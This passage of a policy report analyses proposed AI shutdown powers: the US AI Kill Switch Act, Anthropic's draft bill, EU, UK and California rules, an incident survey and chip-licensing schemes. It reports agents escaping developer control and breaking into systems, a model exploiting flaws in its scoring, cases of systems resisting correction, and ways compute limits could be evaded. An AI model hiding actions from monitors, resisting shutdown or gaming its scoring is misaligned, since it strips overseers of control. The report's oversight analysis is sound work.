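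The gap would grow as algorithms became more efficient and chips cheaper. The reach of the cost test also depends heavily on what DHS counts. The bill refers to the computing power used to develop a system, which might include experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. It doesn't specify whether a company that adapts an existing model must add the computing power used to develop the original. DHS could also replace the cost test with one based on what a system can do, but it would then face the same measurement problems that companies have had with their own thresholds.

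### Would a guaranteed off switch speed adoption?

Supporters say the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and sell them for higher-stakes uses. A hospital or bank might reasonably refuse to let an agent control anything important unless somebody can stop it.

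There is some evidence that buyers value an off switch. Bhargava says that companies are already asking for shutdown terms in their contracts with AI suppliers, because they can no longer shut down a system themselves when it runs in someone else's data centre. This also suggests that the market may provide an off switch without a law, at least for customers large enough to negotiate. A legal requirement would do more for small customers, and for people who aren't customers but might be harmed by an agent.

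But the argument about brakes supports only half of the bill, because the driver controls a car's brakes. A buyer has less to fear from adopting an agent it can stop itself, but has to plan for an additional risk if the government can order its supplier to stop. The June shutdown led to warnings that foreign customers would turn away from American models for this reason. Orders under the bill would require a stated kind of incident and be open to court review, which could reduce that fear if they replaced the improvised use of export law, but the bill leaves that use in place.

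The requirement to maintain the controls is easier to defend than the power to order their use. Bhargava expects some opposition because building them is "costly and burdensome". But for a hosted model, much of the work is already done, as Anthropic's quick withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. It would be harder and more valuable to build controls for research clusters, and controls that can disable one capability while leaving the rest of a service running.

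Lieu also compares the power to issue orders to product recalls. US agencies can remove contaminated food, hazardous toys and cars with safety defects from the market, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. The comparison is good as a matter of principle but weaker on disruption, because thousands of other businesses seldom depend on a recalled toy.

Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the question was about the capability, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want DHS to control it.

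### Objections to the federal power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for Lawfare, that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The bill answers the first question fairly well, by naming one official and two people to consult, but it answers the other two poorly. It doesn't define a shutdown, and its triggers range from mass casualties to an agent that hides a minor action from a monitor.

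Vague triggers also make political misuse possible. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, raises the worry that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill does constrain DHS, which must identify an incident, act in proportion to it, report to Congress and defend the order in court if challenged. But everything before the court stage happens inside the executive branch. An administration in a dispute with a developer could search that company's incident reports for a technical case of concealment, issue an order, and leave the company offline for months while judges considered it. The bill also exempts companies' submissions from public records laws, which encourages candid reporting but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether DHS treats similar companies alike.

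Such an order can have an effect even if DHS never issues it. If a company knows that DHS can choose among many minor incidents to justify an order, it has a reason to please officials on unrelated matters. A narrower list of incidents would reduce this pressure, as would requiring DHS to publish its reasons for an order within a few days, with sensitive technical details removed.

The bill contains little about the losses an order could cause. DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but an order need only be proportionate to the incident. The emergency provisions don't require the Secretary to consider which hospitals or banks rely on the model, or whether they have a fallback. Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the text doesn't contain that rule. A court might still treat an unnecessary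 shutdown as disproportionate.

TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea of a kill switch in principle. But he told Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that detection is "the real bottleneck", since an agent can't be stopped until someone notices what it is doing. He added that stopping an agent doesn't remove the access it has already gained to someone's network. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline may be adequate for learning from an incident, but it does little to speed up the response. In July, the agents went from one break-in to the next within hours.

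Marlin also warns that a shutdown control at every major AI company would be "a prize" for attackers, who might steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Someone who forged a convincing message from DHS might cut off a frontier model for every hospital and defender that used it. The usual protections, such as signed orders, a second person's approval and a call back through a known channel, would help, though each adds some delay. The bill requires none of them, but DHS could include them in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards it must publish within 180 days.

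### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a very different arrangement. In June it had called for governments to be able to block dangerous AI deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

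| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DHS | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Size of harm | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, none for the others | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Causes covered | Unintended conduct, concealment, resistance to shutdown, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control |
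| Role of the court | Reviews the order afterwards | Must approve it beforehand |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Congress would therefore have to decide which bill prevails before passing both as written. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the Kill Switch Act. But the companies could pay the evaluators, and the draft sets no standards for who qualifies as one.

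Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Commerce must first prove a risk of catastrophe, but the judge would have no instruction to weigh that risk against the losses from blocking the model. The Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault, because it ties an order to the seriousness of the incident and leaves out the losses a shutdown would cause.

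Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that wants protection from an unpredictable government. After its experience in June, Anthropic has good reason to want that protection, as well as a commercial interest in it. A spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later defended the role of the courts but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said that the thresholds came from California law and deserved another look, and that the draft was not meant to replace export controls. He also promised to rewrite the clauses that override state law.

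*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's statement and a detailed reply. Cimino compares the proposed procedure to urgent cases in occupational safety. Mowshowitz answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the rule should be to "take it down first and we argue about it later". He adds that officials did this with Fable 5 without a proper procedure, and that a formal power open to quick challenge in court would be much better. He takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

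Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the June shutdown if it had been the government's only route. Most of the public evidence concerned code reviews that weaker models could also do, and Commerce would have struggled to show from it an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft might also have failed to apply to OpenAI's agents in July. They had escaped their developer's control, one of the three causes in the draft, but the known damage was far below the threshold and the attack was over before officials could have prepared a petition.

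The dispute between Cimino and Mowshowitz is partly about how long a model stays offline before a judge reviews the evidence. A possible compromise is an emergency order that takes effect at once and lapses after three days unless a court extends it. Suppose the harm from failing to stop a dangerous model is 99 times the loss from a needless 19-day shutdown. A 19-day shutdown is then justified if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If losses build up evenly, the loss from a needless three-day shutdown is about a sixth as large, and the threshold falls to about 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the court extends the order whenever the danger is real, which may be too much to expect of judges with three days to assess a frontier model.

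This kind of order would also provide the missing restart rule, because service would resume by default unless the government proved its case. Congress would have to forbid DHS from issuing a new order on the same evidence. Otherwise, officials could keep a model offline by issuing a new one every three days.

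## Stopping powers in other laws, and how often harmful AI is stopped

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a US department order a company to stop its own service. Legislators elsewhere have applied stopping powers to other layers, including a control inside a single system, the sale of a model across the European Union, and the data centre. These powers are new or still proposals, so they have almost no record of use. The best evidence on how people stop AI in practice is Perez's survey of 40 governance instruments and 1,213 incidents of harm.

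### A stop button and a recall power in the European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with stopping at two levels. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and banking. The provider must build in a stop button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, which matters most for agents, because they may have half-finished payments or database changes in several places when someone presses the button.

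The button is for the organisation using the system, and no public authority may press it. Article 26 requires that organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk. But Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives users no independent means of finding the risks. A hospital that notices a fault can stop using the system but can't make other hospitals stop. This also means that a mistaken stop disrupts only that hospital's work.

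Responsibility can also fall on a company that has little control over the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its legal provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but its duty to help the new provider mainly covers proving that the system meets the rules. The Act doesn't require the two firms to agree on how to stop the system.

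Article 93 applies to the general-purpose models underneath such systems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is worded as a power to "request" measures, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

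A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a concrete risk, which may lead to an evaluation, but the panel cannot demand access to a model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide which risks are acceptable.

An order under Article 93 would apply to the EU market, so the model could keep running elsewhere. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 suggests that many users would look for a way around the order within a day or so. The order would also do little to stop Europeans from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

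### The British proposal to shut down data centres

By early June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 supporters from several parties had proposed adding a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full text. It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

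- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system.
- An AI system in a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem has a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe, but only after something had gone wrong. The AI system would also have to be available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so a research prototype like the ones OpenAI was testing in July would probably not qualify.

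The clause covers preparation and restart better than the US bill does. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming. The minister would have seven days to give Parliament the reasons for the order.

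The clause attaches the right to go to court to a separate enforcement power, which a minister could use to close premises or turn off systems if an operator seemed to be breaking the rules. Under this right, the High Court could cancel or change the government's requirements and order compensation. However, an operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on the ordinary law for challenging government decisions.

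The clause also doesn't require the minister to try stopping the AI system before closing the building, or to consider the other customers whose work runs there. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said in the Commons debate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of the UK's public cloud market (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Closing one of their data centres could interrupt public services unrelated to the dangerous system.

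MPs debated the clause on 16 June but did not vote on it. Three other amendments went to a vote and failed before the Commons passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net". The article describes Britain's reliance on foreign technology as the other half of the problem. A British minister can't switch off a model that serves British users from a data centre abroad, or keep one running if a foreign government withdraws it. Onwurah had raised the risk of foreign withdrawal in June, citing the US order against Fable 5 four days earlier.

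The government proposed its own changes in October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises a new government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse. Such powers would help officials gather evidence for stopping an AI system but would not let them stop it. The bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote due eight days later, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, so neither the shutdown power nor the government's alternative was yet law.

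Smith worries that regulation will delay Britain's access to new models, and cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. These figures are relevant to the cost of regulation in general, but they don't isolate the effect of stopping powers. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so its 7 per cent must have another cause.

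### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. In specified circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

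SB 1047 defined a shutdown and required a developer carrying one out to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, two matters that the AI Kill Switch Act handles poorly. The developer also had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown. But the shutdown capability was for the developer's own use, and Perez describes the later federal bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system. SB 1047 also covered only versions "under the developer's control", which excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

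Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute, Newsom argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and objected to applying strict standards to even basic functions regardless of where a system is used. That objection has some force against a duty triggered by a model's size, but less against the shutdown capability itself, which restricts nothing until someone uses it.

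In September 2026 Governor Newsom issued an executive order, N-9-26, with recommendations due on 16 November. A governor's order directs state agencies, so it can help prepare a policy, but imposing SB 1047's duty on private developers would ordinarily take a new statute.

Another California proposal shows how narrow a legal stop can be. The PAUSE Act, which failed in 2026, concerned companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying to that user, but not to others, until a human moderator reviewed the conversation. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the company to end a conversation with someone in distress.

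### Seven binding laws out of forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping requirements in laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. An instrument counted if it was binding and either let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in a means of halting. Seven of the forty instruments qualified.

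| Law | Who may or must act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Users, providers, national authorities or the Commission, depending on the article | Signs of risk, or a breach of the Act |
| South Korea's informatisation act | Companies, at the request of the head of a central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's AI act | Companies, on a minister's order | A breach confirmed by an investigation |
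| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct breaches |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct breaches |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers and their licensees | Loss of the system's ability to label AI-made content |

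Only the EU act, the Korean informatisation act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, blocking content or ending a licence. In South Korea, an agency head can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown, but the government may only recommend that companies build one.

None of the seven covers how several companies should coordinate a stop. No instrument in the survey gives anyone power over the servers, chips or electricity a model uses. The British clause would have filled part of that gap.

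The proportion of seven in forty slightly understates how common binding stops are in law. Perez counts the twelve states' chatbot laws as 13 separate instruments. Treating them as one group leaves 28 entries, a quarter of which contain a binding stop. More importantly, the survey excludes laws written for other purposes, such as vehicle codes, and it doesn't cover every country. The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export rule, which a search of AI laws would miss.

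The company policies on the list concern whether to develop or release a model, and do not commit the companies to being able to stop one that is already running. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which its policy calls for halting development. OpenAI paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This response kept most of the research going but was weaker than the policy prescribes for a model known to be at that level.

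### How Perez studied the incidents

The second survey uses the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. He removed those in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without access to each other's answers. For each incident, both received the same summary and up to eight reports. The main questions were whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was missing, the models also recorded whether the gap was legal or technical.

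Perez set the questions before the coding began. He registered the procedure for settling disagreements after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements in 200 incidents, but before he applied it to the whole set. The procedure relied first on his own judgement, then on agreement between the models, then on six fixed rules. He counted any case still unresolved against his argument that stops are rare. These steps limited his freedom to choose answers that suited him, though less than setting everything at the start would have.

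The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some agreement happens by luck. If two coders agree in a share *a* of cases and would agree in a share *c* by chance, Cohen's kappa measures their agreement as

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of cases, because most incidents involved no stop. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32.

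The two models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed the coding in five.

### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the figure to about 86 per cent. The other 241 incidents ended in one of five ways.

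| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic control inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Agencies and courts accounted for 99 of the stops, about two-fifths, mostly under laws not written for AI. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021. US aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. These cases show that general powers can work when a regulator already supervises the activity, as in aviation, or when someone has a legal right to sue.

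The 80 per cent figure does not mean that four-fifths of these systems should have been shut down, because a withdrawal after a single completed harm counts as no stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall knocked into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as unstopped. The database also doesn't record what useful work a stop would have prevented.

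The table probably undercounts automatic controls by a wide margin, because when a filter blocks a dangerous request, there is usually no harm and so no incident to report. Companies also don't announce some of their own stops when they happen, so outsiders can't count them at the time. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its scoring, and had frozen some training environments in April.

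### Missing law or missing technology

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but required legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126) that was missing. These proportions vary by type of harm and by autonomy.

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
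|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of a typical legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. The gap was technical, also of a typical kind, in the 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, whose cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. No regulator's order could have stopped the car in time, because no system could yet recognise the danger.

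The overall result depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to classify harm from AI-made content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal-gap cases. Without those cases, legal gaps make up 257 of the remaining 383, or 67 per cent. If all 249 were instead counted as technical gaps, because no reliable filter could catch the content beforehand, legal gaps would make up only 41 per cent of the 632 cases. Reclassifying all of them would be extreme, but the majority of legal gaps is less secure than the original 80 per cent suggests.

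Perez also found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coding treats a stop as possible even if it would have required inventing new technology, so very little could count as impossible.

### Autonomy and the chance of a stop

Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped. People or automatic controls stopped the system in 18 per cent of incidents involving tools with no autonomy, 23 per cent involving systems that assist a human decision, and 32 per cent involving agents. Among incidents with the same type of harm, the odds of a stop (the chance of a stop divided by the chance of no stop) were about three times as high for agents as for tools with no autonomy.

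Perez doesn't claim to know why. Authorities may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous. Another possible reason is that many of these agents were vehicles, which have an identifiable operator and often a licensing authority. A software agent that anyone can start on a rented server might have neither.

The agents in this study were also unlike the ones that now worry AI developers. The study counted self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and two-thirds of the 120 agent incidents involved physical harm. Only 6 of the 30 unstopped agent cases with a technical gap involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 1 involved another kind of system. The models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at identifying what had stopped a system, although Perez settled the disputed agent cases himself.

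### New powers or new technical means

A simple count of the gaps supports new legal powers, especially for biased scoring systems, fraud and harmful content. In many of those cases the operator could have switched the system off but had no duty to, and nobody else could require it, so new technology would not have solved the problem.

The same data point towards technical means of stopping agents, though there is little evidence on software agents. The Hugging Face break-in does too, because OpenAI already had full authority over the agents it failed to stop in time.

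It therefore makes sense to require developers of powerful agents to build and test controls before officials gain the power to order their use, or at least at the same time. But in 35 per cent of the unstopped incidents, a stop was available and wasn't used. Better evidence, or clearer duties to act on it, might have helped in those cases.

Perez also proposes measures for when a stop fails. The law could require a short delay before some of an agent's actions become irreversible, for example by holding a large transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Physical equipment controlled by an agent could have a manual switch that anyone nearby can use. Hospitals, banks and utilities could have a duty to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Delays would slow some useful work, so Perez would limit them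 to actions harmful enough to justify the wait.

### What the record cannot show about rare catastrophes

The database contains only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither was a catastrophe, and they are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave if it were trying to stay online.

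Even a random sample of this size would leave considerable doubt. If catastrophes involving a resisting agent made up a share *q* of all incidents, the chance of finding none among 1,213 would be (1 − *q*)^1213, which is still 5 per cent when *q* is about 0.25 per cent, or one incident in 400. A much smaller share could still matter enormously if a single event killed thousands of people. The real uncertainty is greater because the database is not a random sample, most of its incidents involve weaker systems than those now in use, and it ends before the Hugging Face break-in.

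The average incident is also a poor guide to the value of a shutdown power. The power might be useless in 1,212 incidents and still be worth having because of the 1,213th. But it might fail in that incident, because the abilities that make a system dangerous could also help it evade shutdown.

Regular exercises, like those in the British clause, would provide some of the missing evidence without waiting for a disaster. They could measure how long an order takes to reach the right people, whether every copy stops, which other services fail and how long recovery takes. Exercises with a cooperative system would not test whether a system could resist being shut down, so developers would also need to run controlled trials with agents that try to avoid it.

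## Licences and limits built into AI chips

A shutdown order works only if the people who hold the machines obey it. Several researchers have therefore proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence. A regulator could then disable a chip by not renewing its licence, even if smugglers had taken the chip abroad and kept it off the internet. The method would also apply to open-weight models, since they need chips too. Its main weakness is that a basic licence controls who may use a chip but doesn't restrict what they do with it.

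### How an offline licence works

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposes a protected security module on each data-centre chip. The module would check for an up-to-date "operating license" and block the chip if it found none. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as software companies do with product keys.

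Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version, called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection:

1. The regulator writes a small file that identifies one chip, carries a licence number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one.
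2. When the chip starts, it verifies that its firmware (its built-in control software) comes from the manufacturer. It then checks the licence's signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
3. The chip records the number in protected memory, so the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

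Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A 30-day licence would allow about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles. Because the meter measures running time, a licence doesn't expire before the owner loads it, so owners could stockpile licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

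### What happens when renewals stop

Suppose a regulator licenses 90,000 continuously running chips for 30 days each and staggers the expiry dates so that 3,000 licences run out every day. If renewals stop, the share still running after *d* days is 1 − *d*/30, unless the owners have spare licences.

| Days after renewals stop | Chips running, no spare licences | Chips running, one spare licence each |
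|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 90,000 |
| 45 | 0 | 45,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

This is far too slow for an emergency like the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July. The owner also chooses which work to drop first, so a dangerous system that needed only 3,000 chips could run until day 29 while the owner shut down everything else.

A large training run could also finish before the licences expire. Without spare licences, the average chip runs for another 15 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 90,000 chips would together perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations. That is more than four times the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders bill, and nearly half of the 10^26 that Kaplan gave as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

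Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. With one-day licences, all 90,000 chips would be idle within a day, but a day-long failure of the licensing service would have the same effect. With 30-day licences, that failure would idle at most 3,000 chips, and none if owners renewed a few days early. In a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore communications or deliver new licences by another route.

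A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a design from the research organisation RAND that limits an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The 90,000 chips would then do the work of 900, which might support a small fallback model for essential users.

Offline licensing is better suited to stolen or smuggled chips. If inspectors find that 500 chips are missing from a data centre, the regulator can stop renewing the licences for those chips without affecting anyone else. Offline licensing could also enforce a long pause in AI development, but it would stop medical research on the same chips too.

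### Limits on size, models and customers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licensing with several other restrictions. It is meant to block training runs above a certain size, not to shut down models already in service.

A computation cap halts a chip or a training run once it has performed a set number of operations. Developers could get around a simple cap by dividing the work. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations, and a developer trains a model in ten stages of 2 × 10^24, each starting from the previous result. Every stage stays under the cap, but the finished model took 2 × 10^25 operations. The proposed remedy would have chips attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up all the operations behind the final weights. Even an accurate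 total would not reflect improvements from distillation or from giving the model more computing power when it runs.

Fixed sets limit how many chips can exchange data quickly. Chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but slowly with any chip outside it, which hampers training across a large cluster. But Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the communication previously needed, at similar performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect fixed sets to need less than a year of research, while Ansari rates the version built into chips as speculative. Ansari also found no analysis of what limit on communication speed would prevent frontier training while permitting ordinary scientific computing.

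Model locking restricts where a trained model can run. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and an outside body releases the decryption key only after assessing the model. This would protect against theft and premature publication. The developer could still run the model internally, so locking would not have prevented the July attack.

Petrie suggests that chip licences could be extended so that a chip runs only approved weights or workloads. A regulator could then withdraw one model and leave others running on the same chips. But further training changes the weights, so every customised version might need its own approval, which would seriously burden small firms that adapt open models.

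A registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. It would restrict nothing by itself, but it would help inspectors notice missing chips. Customer checks require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power and why. A customer can lie about the purpose, or spread the work among several providers so that none sees the total.

### A supervising processor

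Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these designs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding them to AI chips to support international agreements. A second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables itself.

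*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the device as a way to verify claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. A developer could prove that a training run stayed below a limit or used only declared data, without sharing the data or the weights. In principle, a rule could also require a model to run alongside an approved classifier, so that individual requests would be filtered even on models outside the developer's control.

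A flexHEG can check only what someone has expressed as a precise rule. It could confirm that a classifier was running, but not that the classifier judged each request correctly. The extra processor might also slow the AI chip, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much.

| Design | What it restricts | Ability to separate dangerous from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Whether a chip runs | None, though it can exclude unapproved owners |
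| Computation cap | Operations in a training run | By size only |
| Fixed set | The number of closely connected chips | By size only, and it may slow scientific computing |
| Model locking | Where a model's weights can run | Can hold back a model judged dangerous, but not misuse of an approved one |
| Registry | Nothing by itself | None |
| Customer checks | Who can buy or rent computing power | By identity and stated purpose |
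| FlexHEG | Anything covered by a rule the device can check | Partial, and only as good as the rule |

### What today's chips can already do

Current chips have some of the parts needed to enforce licences and limits. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, rejects unauthorised firmware and blocks attempts to reinstall older versions. It also holds cryptographic keys fixed during manufacture, can sign a report about its own state, and has counters that track its operations. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware update could add basic offline licensing to existing chips within a year.

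That approach is faster but less secure. NVIDIA designed the counters to find faults, and owners can reach them through the firmware. Petrie's firmware design also needs memory that an attacker can't reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of it. If each licence uses one bit, monthly licences for five years need 60 bits, but daily ones need more than 1,800. Restarts would use more bits, because the chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers off.

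CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It suggests starting with tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it, before attempting hardware that resists interference. Tamper-evident hardware is easier to build but depends on the owner letting inspectors in.

Petrie's later design spreads thousands of small licence checks across the chip instead of relying on a single security module. Each check controls some essential operation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand checks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The design exists only on paper, and flaws in the checks could block legitimate work.

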